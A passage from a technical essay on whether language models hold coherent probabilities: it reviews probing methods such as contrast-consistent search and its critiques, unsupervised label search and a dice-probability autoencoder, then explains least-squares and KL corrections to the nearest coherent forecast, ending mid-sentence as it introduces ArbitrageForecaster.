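The median distances range from 0.015 to 0.062, but each distance averages over nine numbers, so it can be smaller than the change in an individual probability. Moving 0.10 from "neither" to "true" in one of the three distributions, and changing nothing else, gives a distance of √(0.02 / 9) = 0.047.

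Some of the measured instability may itself be incoherence. The researchers' conditions for coherence imply that

P("Given x, P" is true) ≥ P(P is true) − P(x is false).

If the model gives "Oslo is in Sweden" a 0.30 probability of being false, the belief about Norway can't fall below 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 in a coherent set. The 0.35 in the example is too low, and it is the only reason the belief about Oslo is less stable than the one about Paris. The same error is probably common in the real data, because statements that a model doesn't disbelieve often have a low probability of being false. The probability of "neither" for "Given x, P" was too high in 68% to 97% of pairs. This may be due to the probes rather than the model, since the researchers trained separate probes for conditionals and single statements.

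The training labels could also make the readings look more coherent than the model is. Labels that match whether the statements are true are always coherent, so a probe that predicted every label correctly would be coherent too, even if the model never used the information the probe reads. This might be why city locations, the most clear-cut of the three subjects, came closest to coherence. Mendozza and Søgaard also checked coherence with calibrated probes and found it only moderate, even though accuracy was strong in large models and steering worked.

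Dies and colleagues measured distance from coherence only for pairs of statements. As the three-coin example showed, each pair can be coherent even when no single joint distribution fits them all. Probes trained on "x and P" also gave different conditional probabilities from probes trained on "P and x", although the two sentences describe the same event.

Better evidence that activations can hold a whole distribution comes from an artificial task. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between unseen states and emit symbols. Anyone who knows the rules can compute the exact probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations. The paper compared the probes with several controls, because a model might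 only be tracking the probabilities of the next symbol. In one process, Mess3, the hidden-state and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart. As expected, the activations showed no extra information there.

The researchers fitted a new probe for every sequence, training it on the exact answers at 1,000 positions and testing it on 4,000 others. Nobody has exact answers to train on for events such as a product launch or an election.

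## Finding probabilities by requiring consistency

Nobody can label forecasts in advance, but they must still obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities that the first firm will and won't launch its product must add up to 1. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this requirement in place of labels. They trained a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and argued that few features of a language model other than truth would meet the requirement.

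### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the activations for both. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the last word would be the easiest thing for a probe to detect.

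A linear probe converts the activations into two probabilities: p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. That term alone would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes the probe unless at least one probability is close to 0. The second term alone would allow an output of 0 for everything. The total is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

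| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The incoherent pair 0.4 and 0.4 has a lower loss than 0.5 and 0.5, which is an unintended result of the formula. A bigger problem for forecasts is that 0.6 and 0.4 have sixteen times the loss of 0.9 and 0.1, even though they may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty. The second term pushes the probe towards certainty whether or not the model is certain. This is tolerable for settled facts. Burns and colleagues left calibrating the probabilities to future work.

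The loss also doesn't determine which answers are the true ones. A probe that gives every true text 1 and every false text 0 has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. The researchers reported whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires labels. They also described a way to decide without labels. If two statements have opposite truth values, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group the probe puts that claim in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate such combined claims.

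On ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with absurd questions and answers, the direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the method went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Similar behavior appeared when the added answers were correct, so the extra text may just have disrupted the output. The result therefore doesn't establish that the method found knowledge that the model had but didn't output.

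### Many other features flip under negation

The main objection is that truth is far from the only thing that reverses between a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions will do. Take the property of having an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has

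loss = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

the lowest value possible, although it knows nothing about cats or mammals.

Their second theorem applies to any trained probe, using a corrected loss that treats values near 1 like values near 0. Suppose the probe classifies every question correctly, and we want it to classify by letter count instead. Wherever the two classifications differ, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The resulting probe classifies by letter count and has the same loss on every question as the original.

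These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. The researchers therefore tested what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. The 50 probes differed only in their random starting weights, but not all of them found the added word.

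In a more realistic version, the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer, a feature that also flips under negation. In another test, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. A probe trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers were still readable from the activations.

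The consistency requirement may not have contributed much to the original results either. Principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use the laws of probability, finds the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, it was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Both seem to detect whatever differs most prominently between the two texts, which is sometimes whether they are true.

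*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to sort the pairs of activations into clusters and subtract the averages within each cluster. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, this removes the average difference between them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this remedy on some of their tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and still concluded that prominent distractions are a problem.

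### More events, wordings and probes

Another possible remedy is to require consistency among more events than just an event and its negation. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, observe that the first term of the loss measures the distance to the nearest coherent answers. If a probe outputs 0.70 and 0.40 for an event and its complement, the nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35. Doubling the squared changes and adding them gives 2 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.01, which equals the first term, (0.70 + 0.40 − 1)². The same distance can be computed for any number of related events, so it can replace the first term.

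They propose training several probes, for instance one per layer, on several wordings of several related events, and computing a single distance for all the outputs together. With three layers, two wordings and the four events L, C, "L and C" and "L or C", the probes output 24 numbers. The six numbers for each event must agree, and the four events must fit one joint distribution.

Extra events do make it harder for an arbitrary feature to pass. If a feature assigns 0 or 1 at random to the four product-launch events, 16 patterns are possible and only four are coherent, one for each atom, so it passes with probability 1/4. With ten unrelated sets like this one, a random feature would pass all ten about once in a million times.

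The opinions of a consistent character always satisfy the consistency rules, though. If a prompt features an analyst who is sure that both firms will launch, the analyst can answer yes to all four questions without breaking any law of probability. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist for any method that adds consistency rules, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Burns had suggested elsewhere that there might be only a few such features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few.

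A probe can also be coherent while containing no information about the events. It could use only the grammar to output 0.50 for each individual event, 0.25 for every "and" and 0.75 for every "or". Hess and Levine therefore keep a second term that rewards decisiveness. One of their options measures how uncertain a joint distribution could be while still fitting the corrected outputs. They also consider dropping the second term and using a distance based on logarithms, which counts a given gap more heavily near 0 and 1. If random noise with variance S² affects the probe's log-odds, the expected distance for an event and its complement is about S²p(1 − p)/2. That is 0.125S² at p = 0.5 but only 0.045S² at p = 0.9, so noise alone would favor extreme probabilities, which for forecasts is the same unwanted pressure towards certainty as before.

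Hess and Levine suggest that we might say a model "has beliefs" about the events if the distance across many probes is close to zero. They think of a model's beliefs as arising from a bundle of heuristics that sometimes conflict, with each probe picking up one of them. Beliefs in this sense can be uncertain, as when every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. A large distance could mean either that the model has no belief or that the probes missed it.

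This is a reasonable idea, but a small distance is weak evidence if training minimized it. The distance would also have to stay small for events and wordings not used in training. Even then, agreement between layers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. Hess and Levine present this part of their work as a proposal and trained no probes to test it.

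### An autoencoder for dice probabilities

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) applied a consistency requirement to events that really are uncertain. They asked questions about dice, such as "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?", and paired each with its complement, here rolling a number other than 5. They used 1,728 questions for training and 480 for testing. The test questions used combinations of dice absent from training, such as six rolls of a six-sided die. For each question, they recorded the last layer's activations for the final token in Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google.

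They then trained an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses the thousands of activations into ten latent variables, z₁ to z₁₀, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the activations from them. Write e for the activations of a question and e′ for those of its complement. Training alternates between two objectives:

1. Reconstruct e from (z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀).
2. Flip the sign of the first variable and predict e′ from (−z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀).

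The second objective encourages the network to put whatever distinguishes an event from its complement into z₁, and everything they share, such as the number of dice, into the other nine variables. Since log-odds also change sign when an event is replaced by its complement, the researchers treat z₁ as log-odds and convert it back into a probability. Ignoring a scaling constant, a z₁ of 0.69 gives 0.67, and −0.69 gives 0.33. A penalty also keeps all ten variables close to a normal distribution centered on zero. The autoencoder never receives the true probabilities or the ones Gemma writes.

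In the table, incoherence is how far, on average, the probabilities of an event and its complement are from summing to 1. The encoder processes the two questions separately, so the sum need not be exactly 1. All figures are for the test questions.

| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then normalized | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
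| Recovered from activations | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flipping objective | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities are much more coherent than the stated ones, but so are the stated ones after normalizing, which means dividing both answers by their sum, so that 0.50 and 0.60 become 0.45 and 0.55. A single pair of zeros among the 480 pairs would produce the remaining incoherence of 0.002, since two zeros can't be normalized. Zhu and colleagues report no significant difference in coherence between normalizing and the autoencoder, but normalizing did better, with a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.006, far below the autoencoder's 0.031 to 0.045.

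Accuracy did not improve either. The recovered probabilities had a slightly higher squared error than the stated ones, though the difference could be due to chance. In a replication with Llama-3.1-8B on the training questions, incoherence fell from 0.24 to 0.07, but the error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. By contrast, putting both questions in one prompt and letting Gemma reason first reduced incoherence to almost zero and the error to 0.07. These results therefore don't support the idea that the activations contain better probabilities than the model can write. The recovered and stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that they contain mostly the same information.

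The experiment shows that a quantity related to probability can be found in the activations without labels, and that the sign-flipping objective helps to isolate it. Without that objective, no latent variable clearly reversed between an event and its complement. The supervised probe's failure is less informative, because the probe fitted the training questions almost perfectly but did very badly on new ones. This is typical of overfitting, so a more constrained probe would have been a fairer comparison.

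Another weakness is that the two objectives don't determine which sign of z₁ means "likely". When the researchers used earlier layers, the correlation with the true probabilities on the training questions changed from 0.77 at layer 29 to −0.76 at layer 25. The relationship was about as strong but reversed, so likely events got low probabilities. Someone without the true answers would need at least a few events of known probability to find the right sign.

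The wording of the questions could also explain some of the success. Rolling one particular number is usually unlikely, and rolling "a number other than" it is usually likely. A variable that detected only the words "other than" would flip between the two questions and still correlate with the truth.

### Labels that predict each other

Instead of looking for a direction in the activations, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of true/false labels that make sense together. They show the model many labelled examples, hide one label and measure the probability that the model gives it. Repeating this for every example and adding the logarithms gives the mutual predictability of the set:

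Σᵢ ln P(label i | example i, all other examples with their labels).

If the model gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.9 in this way, the score is 10 × ln(0.9) = −1.05. If the labels follow no pattern the model can detect and each gets 0.5, the score is −6.93. Labeling everything true would also score well because the labels would be easy to predict, so the method subtracts a penalty for each logical contradiction, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the total score improves.

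Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of contrast-consistent search and of models trained on external labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Mutually predictable labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
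| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgments for the third. The method without these labels nearly matched the one that used them, though some of its advantage over contrast-consistent search probably comes from adjusting the model's own weights instead of fitting a linear probe.

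As a control, the researchers made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but with randomly placed errors. These labels worked considerably worse as examples. The researchers suspect that the search produces labels closer to the model's own understanding of the task, including its mistakes. We would expect this if the method recovered the model's beliefs, but also if it recovered the views of a typical writer.

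The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the method's successes. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, under which a coherent set of answers has a short description. Preferring coherent answers protects against overfitting, and it works well because a pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated its data. On this account, accuracy comes from what the model learned in pretraining, since coherence alone adds no facts.

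Canavan and colleagues tested whether such methods still work when something other than truth is prominent. They replaced mutual predictability with a method that needs less computation and had reached similar accuracy in earlier work. It repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tested contrast-consistent search, principal components and combinations of probes. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, while extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points for most of them. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched the facts.

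The methods also gave confident scores where confidence wasn't warranted. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which are neither true nor false in the same sense. Under every method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variance in scores, where 50% would mean that the method was as decisive about values as about mathematics. This may be the most damaging result for someone who wants probabilities, because a method can't recover a belief of 0.5 unless it can output "uncertain" where it should.

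### Controls for a recovered belief

Anyone who finds a consistent quantity inside a model should first compare it with simple baselines. Farquhar and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues both include probes with random weights. These matter because picking the better of two directions after seeing the results guarantees at least 50% accuracy. For probabilities, the natural comparison is with the model's stated answers after normalization. If the recovered numbers are no more accurate than these, looking inside the network has had no practical benefit.

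It also helps to train the same probe from many random starting points and report every result. Burns and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten, which would have hidden the split that Farquhar and colleagues found among their 50. If probes with similar losses give different answers, the consistency requirement has not determined what the model believes.

Irrelevant text shouldn't change a recovered probability or a stated one. A tester can check this by adding a distraction, such as a random word at the end of each question or an opinion that the prompt says was chosen by a coin toss.

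A probe can also be tested on laws of probability that weren't used to train it. For example, a probe trained only on negation should also satisfy the rules for "and" and "or", and most arbitrary features would fail this test. To check whether the probe has found a character's beliefs instead, the tester could ask the same questions in prompts whose characters disagree, and look for a quantity that stays the same across them. That quantity could still be the view of an average writer, which might be present in every prompt.

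Dice and coins can settle the sign and the scale, since their probabilities are known. The comparison should use questions with the same wording, for instance only those about sums "greater than" some number, so that phrases like "other than" can't explain the result. The tester can also steer the recovered quantity and check that the stated probabilities change to match, as with labelled probes. Zhu and colleagues call intervening on their latent variables a natural next step, but they did not try it.

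## Correcting answers to the nearest coherent distribution

In the dice experiment, probabilities recovered from a model's activations were no more accurate than its written ones. Someone who needs a coherent set of probabilities will therefore usually start from the written answers and change them as little as possible. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed a rule for doing this, the coherent approximation principle, which they designed for panels of human experts. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the rule picks the coherent probabilities that minimize the sum of squared changes. The user doesn't have to decide which answer is wrong, and experts can skip questions.

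### Finding the nearest point

The model gave 0.60 for L, 0.50 for C, 0.20 for "L and C" and 0.80 for "L or C". These are the coordinates of a point in a space with four dimensions. Each atom is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens in it and a 0 for every event that doesn't:

- Both launch: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- Only L: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- Only C: (0, 1, 0, 1)
- Neither: (0, 0, 0, 0)

A joint distribution gives each atom a weight, and the probabilities it produces are the weighted average of these four points. So the coherent answers fill the solid shape whose corners are the atoms. This shape is convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The model's answers are a point outside this shape.

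At every point in the shape, P(L) + P(C) equals P(L and C) + P(L or C). The model's sums differ by 0.10, and the total of the squared changes is smallest when each of the four answers moves by the same amount, 0.025. The least-squares correction lowers the probabilities of L and C to 0.575 and 0.475, and raises those of "L and C" and "L or C" to 0.225 and 0.825. Subtraction then gives the probabilities of the atoms. The probability that both firms launch is 0.225, that only L happens is 0.575 − 0.225 = 0.35, that only C happens is 0.475 − 0.225 = 0.25, and that neither happens is 1 − 0.825 = 0.175. None of these is negative and they add up to 1, so the corrected answers are coherent. If one had been negative, the nearest coherent point would have been elsewhere, on the surface of the shape, and solving a quadratic program (a standard type of optimization problem) would have found it.

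These are the same even changes that gave the arbitrage profit, but the profit often doesn't determine a unique correction. An answer to an unrelated question could move by up to 0.025 without affecting the profit, whereas least squares leaves that answer unchanged. Hess and Levine prove that the nearest coherent answers are unique for a broad class of distances that includes least squares.

### A distance that respects extreme probabilities

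Least squares treats a change from 0.50 to 0.52 like a change from 0.01 to 0.03, although the second one triples the probability. An alternative is the binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a corrected probability p and a stated probability q, it is

f(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

and we add this up over all the questions. It measures how much more surprised someone should expect to be when relying on q if the true probability is p.

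At the nearest point, the total distance must increase at the same rate whichever answer we move slightly further, or we could reduce it by moving one answer more and another less. Under least squares, this rate is proportional to how far the answer has already moved, while under binary KL it equals the change in the answer's log-odds so far. Under binary KL, each answer's log-odds must therefore move by the same amount λ, down for L and C and up for the other two. A numerical search gives λ = 0.123 as the value that makes the two sums equal.

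| | Stated probability | Log-odds | Shifted log-odds | KL correction | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.600 | 0.405 | 0.282 | 0.570 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.123 | 0.469 | 0.475 |
| L and C | 0.200 | −1.386 | −1.263 | 0.220 | 0.225 |
| L or C | 0.800 | 1.386 | 1.509 | 0.819 | 0.825 |

The answers 0.20 and 0.80 move by about 0.02, and the two nearer the middle move by about 0.03. The atoms are 0.220, 0.350, 0.249 and 0.181, so the choice of distance hardly matters in this case.

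### Why the corrected answers score better whatever happens

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that the right correction improves the total score in every possible outcome. This is a stronger reason to use the nearest point than keeping the changes small.

The theorem is about proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster expects to minimize only by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error is not, because someone who believes 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.60 and only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. Each proper rule has a matching distance, which is the extra penalty one should expect for reporting q when the probability is p. This distance is (p − q)² for squared error and binary KL for the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln of the probability given to the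 actual outcome.

According to the theorem, for every incoherent set of answers there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every atom. If a set is already coherent, any other set has a higher penalty in at least one atom. The proof shows that the coherent set nearest to the incoherent one, under the distance that matches the penalty, lowers the total penalty in every atom by at least the distance between the two sets.

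The geometry is easiest to see for squared error, where the total error in an atom is the squared distance from the answers to that atom's corner of the shape. In the triangle formed by the stated answers q, the nearest coherent point p and any corner v, the angle at p must be at least 90°, because otherwise a small step from p towards v would stay inside the shape and come closer to q. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from q to v is then at least the sum of the squared distances from q to p and from p to v.

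For the product launches, the squared distance from q to p is 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025, and the gain is exactly that in each atom:

| What happens | Squared error, stated answers | Squared error, corrected answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both launch | 1.0900 | 1.0875 | 0.0025 |
| Only L | 0.4900 | 0.4875 | 0.0025 |
| Only C | 0.6900 | 0.6875 | 0.0025 |
| Neither | 1.2900 | 1.2875 | 0.0025 |

The gain is the same every time because the answers broke an equation. When they break an inequality, the gain can be larger for some atoms. In an example from Predd and colleagues, an event E can happen only if F does, and the stated probabilities are 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F. The least-squares correction gives both events 0.75, at a squared distance of 0.08 from the stated probabilities. The gain is 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, but 0.48 if only F happens.

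The original theorem assumes that the scoring rule is continuous and that the total penalty is a sum over events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that drop the second assumption but still require continuity. Similar reasoning works for whole models. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) projects a model onto the set of models that answer paraphrases identically, and proves that the projection brings the model closer to an ideal coherent model.

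### What the guarantee leaves open

A gain of 0.0025 is tiny next to total errors of 0.49 to 1.29, and the gain is even smaller for a nearly coherent model. In the stock experiment by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B's 14 answers were on average within about 0.002 of a coherent set. At that distance, the guaranteed gain is at most 14 × 0.002² = 0.000056 in total, compared with an average squared error of about 0.2 per question. The correction improves the score whichever atom occurs, so the improvement can't come from information about which one will.

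The guarantee also requires the correction to match the score. The least-squares correction raises the total logarithmic penalty by 0.056 if neither firm launches, and the KL correction raises the total squared error by 0.017 if both launch. Other ways of making the answers coherent may have no guarantee at all. For instance, raising "L or C" to 0.90 and leaving the other answers unchanged fixes the contradiction, but adds 0.17 to the squared error if neither firm launches.

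The guarantee applies to the total, so individual answers can get worse. Suppose the well-founded probabilities for the two launches are 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80, which are coherent. The model gets three right but misreads the question about both firms and confidently answers 0.02 instead of 0.30.

| | Well-founded | Stated | Least squares | Binary KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.495 |
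| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.395 |
| L and C | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| L or C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.860 |

Least squares moves every answer by 0.07, so the three good answers each get worse by as much as the bad one improves. The total squared distance from the well-founded probabilities still falls, from 0.078 to 0.059. Binary KL does worse here because it penalizes changes to answers near 0 more heavily. It barely changes the 0.02, and it lowers the probabilities of L and C by more than 0.10. If the model had answered exactly 0, binary KL couldn't have changed that answer, because any change would make the divergence infinite. Such answers need a cutoff first, as they do for log-odds residuals.

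### Weighting answers by reliability

The obvious remedy is to let the correction change unreliable answers more. We give less reliable answers a smaller weight wᵢ and minimize the weighted sum of squared changes. When the answers break a single equation like this one, each change is proportional to 1/wᵢ. If the misread answer has a weight of one tenth and the others have a weight of 1, the correction raises the misread answer from 0.02 to 0.235 and changes each of the others by only 0.02.

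Choosing the weights is the hard part. Predd and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares gives the most likely coherent probabilities if each stated answer is a coherent one plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance. If the variance differs between questions, the same reasoning gives each answer a weight of 1 divided by its variance. A tester can estimate that variance by repeating the question in different wordings. If the original answer of 0.80 for "L or C" has a third of the variance of the others, it gets three times their weight, and the corrected answers are 0.57, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.81.

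Weighting answers by how steady they are works only if steady answers are also accurate. A model that misreads a question the same way in every wording gives a steady wrong answer, which would get a high weight. It is better to base the weights on how accurately the model answers similar questions with known answers, since the weak point differs between models. In Potash's experiment on hidden variables, the weak point was mostly the direct answers for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the other answers for Claude Haiku 5.5. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, it was mainly the probabilities of the hidden variable itself, so those would get less weight.

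Ignoring one of two conflicting answers amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which can greatly change the results. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested the commercial model Jev and Laya, a system with about 421 million parameters, on sorting requests into 150 specific types within ten broad categories. It compared each system's direct probabilities for the types with rebuilt ones, which multiply the probability of a category by the probability of a type given that category. Both sets add up to 1, yet switching from direct to rebuilt probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. On another set of requests, switching raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.046 to 0.124. Rebuilding is not a nearest-point correction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

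The choice of questions also weights the answers in unintended ways. If someone also asks for the probability that the first firm won't launch, and the model answers 0.40, that answer matches the 0.60 for P(L) and adds no information. But least squares now counts any change to P(L) twice, so P(L) falls only to 0.586 instead of 0.575, and the other answers move further. Hess and Levine raise this problem for experts who are each coherent, and argue that the result shouldn't depend on whether a forecaster states something that follows from their other forecasts. A simple precaution is to include the complement of every event or of none.

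### Combining several wordings or several sources

When the same question has several answers, each distance implies a way of averaging them. Least squares averages the probabilities. Binary KL averages the log-odds, so answers of 0.60 and 0.90 become 0.79 instead of 0.75, and extreme answers count for more. Hess and Levine also consider the transpose, f(q, p), which swaps the stated and corrected probabilities in the formula. Like least squares, it averages the probabilities, and it can move an answer away from 0. They justify it for sources that each report how often an event occurred in independent trials. If each source is weighted by its number of trials, minimizing the transposed divergence gives the most likely coherent probabilities.

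With several incoherent sources, one can correct each source and then pool the results, or pool first and correct once. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, examines when the order matters. In his example, two experts assess whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 0.5 to yes and 0.1 to no, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 on Amira and 0.6 on Benito, the final probability of yes is:

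| Pooling and correction | Correct first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
| Average, least squares | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Average, normalization | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Geometric average, normalization | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Geometric average, least squares | 0.458 | 0.496 |

Normalization, which divides each answer by the sum of the answers, is also a nearest-point correction, under a different version of the KL divergence. A geometric average multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then normalizes. For a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, Pettigrew proves that ordinary averages pair with least squares and geometric averages with normalization. He doesn't claim that this settles which pair to use, but an argument for one method in a pair is also an argument for the other.

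Even with least squares, the order of averaging and correcting can matter when the answers break an inequality. Suppose one wording gives 0.60 for "L and C" and 0.40 for L, which is impossible, and another gives 0.10 and 0.50. The averages, 0.35 and 0.45, are already coherent. Correcting the first wording before averaging changes its answers to 0.50 and 0.50, so the averages become 0.30 and 0.50. For different wordings put to one model, averaging first seems better. With least squares, it gives the same result as correcting all the answers in one step. It also avoids a bias. Noise in single answers will sometimes push "L and C" above L, and correcting each wording separately would lower "L and C" each time without ever raising it.

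Pooling alone isn't enough if the sources answered different questions. Predd and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms*, describe three judges who are each coherent:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| p and q | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The averages make "p and q" twice as probable as q. Least squares gives both of them 0.15 and leaves p alone.

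### When there are too many atoms to list

Solving the problem exactly requires a variable for every atom. One set of forecasts that Predd and colleagues used was built from 30 basic events, so it would need 2³⁰ variables, or more than a billion. They also note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It includes the problem of deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true, because if every formula is given a probability of 1, the answers are coherent only if some atom makes them all true.

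They solve this by correcting small groups of related events in turn. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to L, 0.50 to "not L" and 0.58 to "L and C".

1. L and "not L" must add up to 1, so they become 0.55 and 0.45.
2. "L and C" is now more probable than L, so both become 0.565.
3. L and "not L" now add up to 1.015, so they become 0.5575 and 0.4425.
4. Further rounds bring L and "L and C" to 0.56 and "not L" to 0.44.

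The theorem applies to each step separately, so no step can increase the total squared error, whatever the outcome. The process can therefore stop at any time without leaving that error higher than it was at the start.

Predd and colleagues tested this on five sets of human forecasts about shares, the economy, basketball and house prices. Each set came from 17 to 47 people, who each assessed 34 events. Correcting all 1,598 forecasts about shares together took about 10 seconds on a 1 GHz computer, where an earlier method had taken hours. Individually corrected forecasts about shares had an average squared error of 0.273, almost the same as the 0.272 from an exact calculation.

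| Average squared error | Shares | Economy | Basketball 1 | Basketball 2 | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person corrected | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Simple average of people | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| All forecasts corrected together | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

The theorem predicts that correction will reduce the squared error, but it doesn't predict by how much. Correcting each person's answers also widened the gap between the average probability they gave to events that happened and the average they gave to events that didn't. This occurred in all five collections, although the theorem does not guarantee it. The people were much less coherent than recent language models, though, so similar gains are unlikely for the best models. Even after correction, individual forecasts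 about shares and housing scored worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which always gives a squared error of 0.25.

Small groups can miss a contradiction. Predd and colleagues grouped each "and" or "or" event with its two components, so no group had more than three events. This process would leave the four answers about the product launches unchanged, because the answers for {L, C, "L and C"} and for {L, C, "L or C"} are each coherent. Only a group containing all four events would reveal the contradiction. Larger groups reveal more contradictions but take longer to correct, and the number of atoms in a group limits its size.

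### A forecaster that corrects itself

The forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built to satisfy chosen checks is called ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question as follows:

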